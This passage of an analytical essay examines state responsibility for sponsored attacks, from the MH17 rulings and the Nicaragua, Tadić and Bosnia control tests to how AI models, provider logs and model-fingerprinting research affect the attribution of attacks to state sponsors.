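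On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where separatists backed by Russia were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died. Global Issues' *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight* (2025) describes how the Netherlands set up a joint investigation team with Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. The team traced the missile to a vehicle-mounted Buk air-defence system that had come from Russia.

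Dutch prosecutors charged four men linked to the separatists. In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted three of them, two Russians and a Ukrainian, and sentenced them to life in prison in their absence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia responsible for MH17 downing, international law violations in Ukraine*. A criminal court tries individuals, so the verdict did not decide whether Russia was responsible.

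Two international bodies decided this in 2025. On 12 May the council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, voted that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in September, contesting the council's jurisdiction and findings of fact, according to AP (2025).

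The second ruling came on 9 July, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). The judges found beyond reasonable doubt that Russia had sent the Buk after the separatists asked for anti-aircraft weapons. They could not tell whether a Russian crew member or a separatist had fired the missile, but they held Russia responsible either way because, in their view, the separatists had from 11 May 2014 depended so completely on Russia that they were in effect part of the Russian state.

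Russia took no part in that stage of the case. Only Russia knew who had been in the vehicle and what they had done to identify the target, and it had refused to let investigators question the commander of the brigade concerned. The judges inferred from this silence and the other evidence that nobody had properly checked what the missile was aimed at. They thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military plane.

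The judges could therefore hold Russia responsible without knowing who had fired, whereas after Abqaiq the UN knew whose weapons had been used but could not assign responsibility for the attack. A state that arms a group from a distance is unlikely to face a similar finding, because few groups depend on a sponsor so completely. The families have also gained little from the finding so far, because the court postponed its decision on compensation and Russia had already left the human rights convention in 2022.

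### How much control makes a state responsible

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts treat much of them as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty. Article 4 makes a state responsible for its own organs, such as its army, and the European judges applied it to the separatists. Article 8 makes a state responsible for anyone else who is "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state when they carry out the act.

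Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even decisive help with funding, training, weapons, choice of targets and planning did not make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

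The ICJ tightened the test for attributing an armed group's acts to a state in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The state must have controlled, or given instructions for, each operation in which the violations occurred, rather than just having general control over the group.

The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in the *Tadić* appeal (1999). It required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, which means the state must finance, train, equip or otherwise support the group and also help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state need not order any particular attack. The tribunal was deciding whether a war counted as international. In 2007 the ICJ accepted that the test might suit that purpose but rejected it for deciding state responsibility. Some lawyers still use it.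 Musmeci, in *The “MH17” judgment and its legal implications*, considers whether Russia had overall control of the separatists.

No court has yet applied either test to AI. The table gives the likely results for three kinds of help.

| What the sponsor does | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies weights | No, because the group chooses its own operations | Not from the gift alone |
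| Runs the model for the group | No, unless its officers also direct the attack | Possibly, if it also arms the group and helps plan its campaign |
| Produces the target list | Not if the group is free to ignore the list, but yes if the sponsor orders the strike | Probably, if it also arms or funds the group |

The target list is the hardest case. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that helping to choose the Contras' targets did not make the United States responsible for their acts, so a list of suggested targets would probably not make a sponsor responsible now. An order to hit a particular refinery tonight would be an instruction under Article 8. AI could blur the distinction between suggestions and orders. If a sponsor's software sends coordinates straight to a militia's launchers and the crews always fire at them, the sponsor could call the messages advice, but a court would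 have good reason to treat them as orders.

A sponsor that runs the model can stop the service, which resembles control but may not meet the legal test for it. The United States could also have cut off the Contras, and the ICJ did not accept their dependence on American help as proof of control.

A sponsor that is not legally responsible for an attack can still be responsible for its own help. The ICJ held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, and that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. Supplying a model adapted to guide missiles looks much like arming or training, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, especially if the group could have downloaded it anyway.

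Some of these duties depend on what the sponsor knew. The ICJ held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A sponsor that runs the model can read the group's requests, so its own records might prove that it knew of a planned attack. It can more easily deny such knowledge if it only hands over the weights. The law therefore gives sponsors a reason to prefer handing over weights, which they cannot later withdraw.

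### When skill stops being a clue

Investigators have long used the skill shown in a hack to judge whether a state or amateurs were behind it, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its cases involved two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) in one month.

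Suppose, for illustration, that states are behind 20% of attacks, and that 80% of state attacks look sophisticated but only 5% of the others do. A sophisticated-looking attack then has an 80% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the share of other attacks that look sophisticated from 5% to 60%, that chance falls to 25%, even though states are attacking exactly as before. Knowing that an attack looks sophisticated would then raise the chance that a state was behind it only from 20% to 25%.

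Anthropic's cases don't establish how common such attackers are, and its analysts still treat sophistication as some evidence of state involvement. In a case about Chinese research on microwave weapons, they inferred "state-grade tradecraft" partly from how sophisticated the user's work was.

Other clues still help investigators trace attacks. Anthropic linked one spying campaign to Russia because an operator spoke Russian, the methods matched those of a known Russian group, and the targets were mostly Ukrainian and European government bodies and drone makers. A French-speaking thief with suspected links to ShinyHunters used AI agents but still exposed his own server's address.

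The same problem affects physical weapons. The panel that examined the Abqaiq attack relied mainly on how much fuel the weapons carried and the direction they came from, but it also argued that the attack required technical and military know-how that the Houthis were not known to have. That argument would be weaker now that a cell in northern Yemen has used a chatbot in place of software engineers. The range estimate would be just as strong, because 25 litres of fuel would still not be enough to fly 1,200 kilometres.

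### What a provider's records can establish

Governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic found the Yemen cell in its own records, without a captured missile. A company that hosts a model can see what users ask for, when they ask and which accounts appear to belong together. These records can reveal a weapons programme while it is still at the design stage, before there is any wreckage to trace.

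The records contained much less information about who had directed the work, and Anthropic did not name an organisation. Logs record what users type, and engineers have little reason to tell a chatbot who is paying them.

When users do say who they work for, they may be lying. The Russian freelancers who designed a drone swarm claimed to have money from the defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Another user said he was a supplier to the American defence industry, but Anthropic thought he worked with a Chinese weapons manufacturer. Anthropic had more success tracing a user who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. Account data and flagged conversations linked him to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Even that evidence only identifies an employer, and a court would still want to know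 who ordered the work.

Outsiders also have to trust the company. It decides which cases to publish and how much evidence to show, and it has an interest in appearing vigilant. A court would need the records themselves and proof that nobody had altered them. Investigators could compare the company's records with payment records, network data from other companies and any computers they seized.

If the sponsor runs the model, the sponsor also holds the records. Judges may then have to draw inferences from its silence, as they did in the MH17 case. The MH17 judges could do that because they already had strong evidence about the Buk missile system and where it came from. Judges would be able to infer much less from a sponsor's silence about a server that nobody can prove exists.

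A group that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware leaves no provider logs. The download site may have a record, but a popular model has many downloaders, and a copy passed on by memory stick leaves no download record. In the Chinese air-defence project, the developer also ran a model on an internal network, and Anthropic knew of it only because he had connected it to software he was building with Claude. If he had used only that model, Anthropic would have seen nothing. Investigators would then have to capture a computer or find a witness.

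### Naming the model

Investigators who have only a phishing email, a piece of code or a captured hard drive can still try to identify the model involved. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences between the chatbots' writing largely remained when another model rewrote or translated the text.

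The classifier had an error rate of about 3% when choosing among five known models. In an investigation, the text could come from a sixth model, and the classifier would still name one of the five. Real evidence may also be a few lines of code that a person has edited, and the same accuracy may not hold for that.

Investigators have a better chance of identifying a model if they can query it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a tool called *LLMmap* that sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. The tool could identify the model behind a working chatbot or an AI agent that answers messages, but it can't be used on a document left behind after an attack.

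The strongest evidence of a model's origin comes from its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models began from separate training runs. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models. They still worked when one of the models had been trained much further, so a militia could not easily disguise a downloaded model by adapting it. However, investigators would first have to capture the militia's copy of the weights to run the tests.

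All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to tell apart. Distillation could also make models' writing more alike. Some services secretly forward requests to a competitor's model, so a militia may have received text written by Claude from a company it believed was selling a different model.

Even a certain identification of the model would usually say little about who supplied it. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that a sponsor gave a group its AI. They discover that the group uses a popular open-weight model, which half of sponsored groups and 40% of the others would choose. The suspicion rises only to 35%. If the model had been private to the sponsor, and only 1% of unsponsored groups could have obtained it by theft or a leak, the suspicion would rise to about 96%. (These figures are invented too.)

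A fuel-pressure sensor is better evidence than a downloaded model because its manufacturer sold it to a particular buyer and could look up the sale. Copies of a downloaded model are identical and carry no record of who has had them. Adapting a model could make it easier to trace. If captured weights turned out to contain unpublished Iranian test data, investigators could use that data almost like a serial number, although it would show where the data came from more reliably than who had delivered the model.

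### Does weaker tracing encourage sponsors?

The transfer inequality implies that a sponsor that fears retaliation should give armed groups more help if victims are less likely to identify the sponsor. AI should therefore make sponsorship more tempting if downloaded models leave no logs and a skilled attack no longer suggests that a state was involved.

The usual reply is that victims identify sponsors mainly from politics and logistics. They know which governments have armed a group for years, where its money comes from and who gains from an attack. Lieber and Press argued this about nuclear weapons, and both cases in this section fit it to some extent, since governments acted before the formal findings. Pompeo blamed Iran within hours of the Abqaiq attack, nine months before UN officials had confirmed the origin of the weapons. The European Union agreed much tougher sanctions on Russia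 less than two weeks after the loss of MH17 and more than eight years before the verdict in The Hague.

The reply's political argument is strong, because a downloaded model does not erase forty years of Iranian support for Hezbollah. Its logistical argument is weaker, because some of the best evidence about Abqaiq came from a shipment. The Navy could seize missile sections from a boat and compare them with the wreckage, but it cannot do the same with a file transfer. Sponsors that also send engines, money and trainers will still leave such traces, though these may reveal the sponsorship in general without connecting it to a particular attack.

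A simple formula combines the two kinds of evidence. Let $p_t$ be the chance that technical evidence identifies the sponsor and $p_o$ the chance that everything else does. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_t)(1 - p_o)$$

Suppose AI cuts $p_t$ from 0.6 to 0.1. For a well-known sponsor such as Iran, with a $p_o$ of 0.7, the total falls only from 88% to 73%. For a government that nobody suspects, with a $p_o$ of 0.1, it falls from 64% to 19%. AI therefore protects an unsuspected sponsor far more than a well-known one.

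Even a modest fall in the chance of being identified can change a sponsor's decision. With the invented values used earlier for guided missiles, a sponsor goes ahead if that chance is below 75%. The well-known sponsor would have refused before and would now narrowly agree. The unsuspected sponsor would have agreed in both cases, but its expected loss from retaliation drops by about 70%. For a nuclear weapon, neither sponsor's decision would come close to changing.

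The two kinds of evidence are not really independent. Investigators use their suspicions to decide where to look for parts, and a government can use those parts to persuade allies who distrust its suspicions. In December 2019, a cautious ally could still point out that the UN had not confirmed the American account of the Abqaiq attack. But investigators who always blame the usual sponsor will sometimes be wrong, and another state could exploit that by secretly helping the same group.

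Identification also deters sponsors only if it leads to punishment. After Abqaiq, the United States imposed new sanctions on Iran and sent troops to Saudi Arabia, but it is not publicly known to have struck Iran in response. A sponsor watching might have concluded that it had little to fear from being identified. If so, worse tracing would change its decision less than the argument implies.

No state is publicly known to have given an armed group an AI model, so there is not yet any evidence on whether AI has made sponsors bolder. The claim that it has is most plausible for moderately severe attacks sponsored by governments with no known tie to the group. Outsiders are also least likely to discover transfers in these cases, so a lack of recorded cases will be poor evidence that they are not happening.
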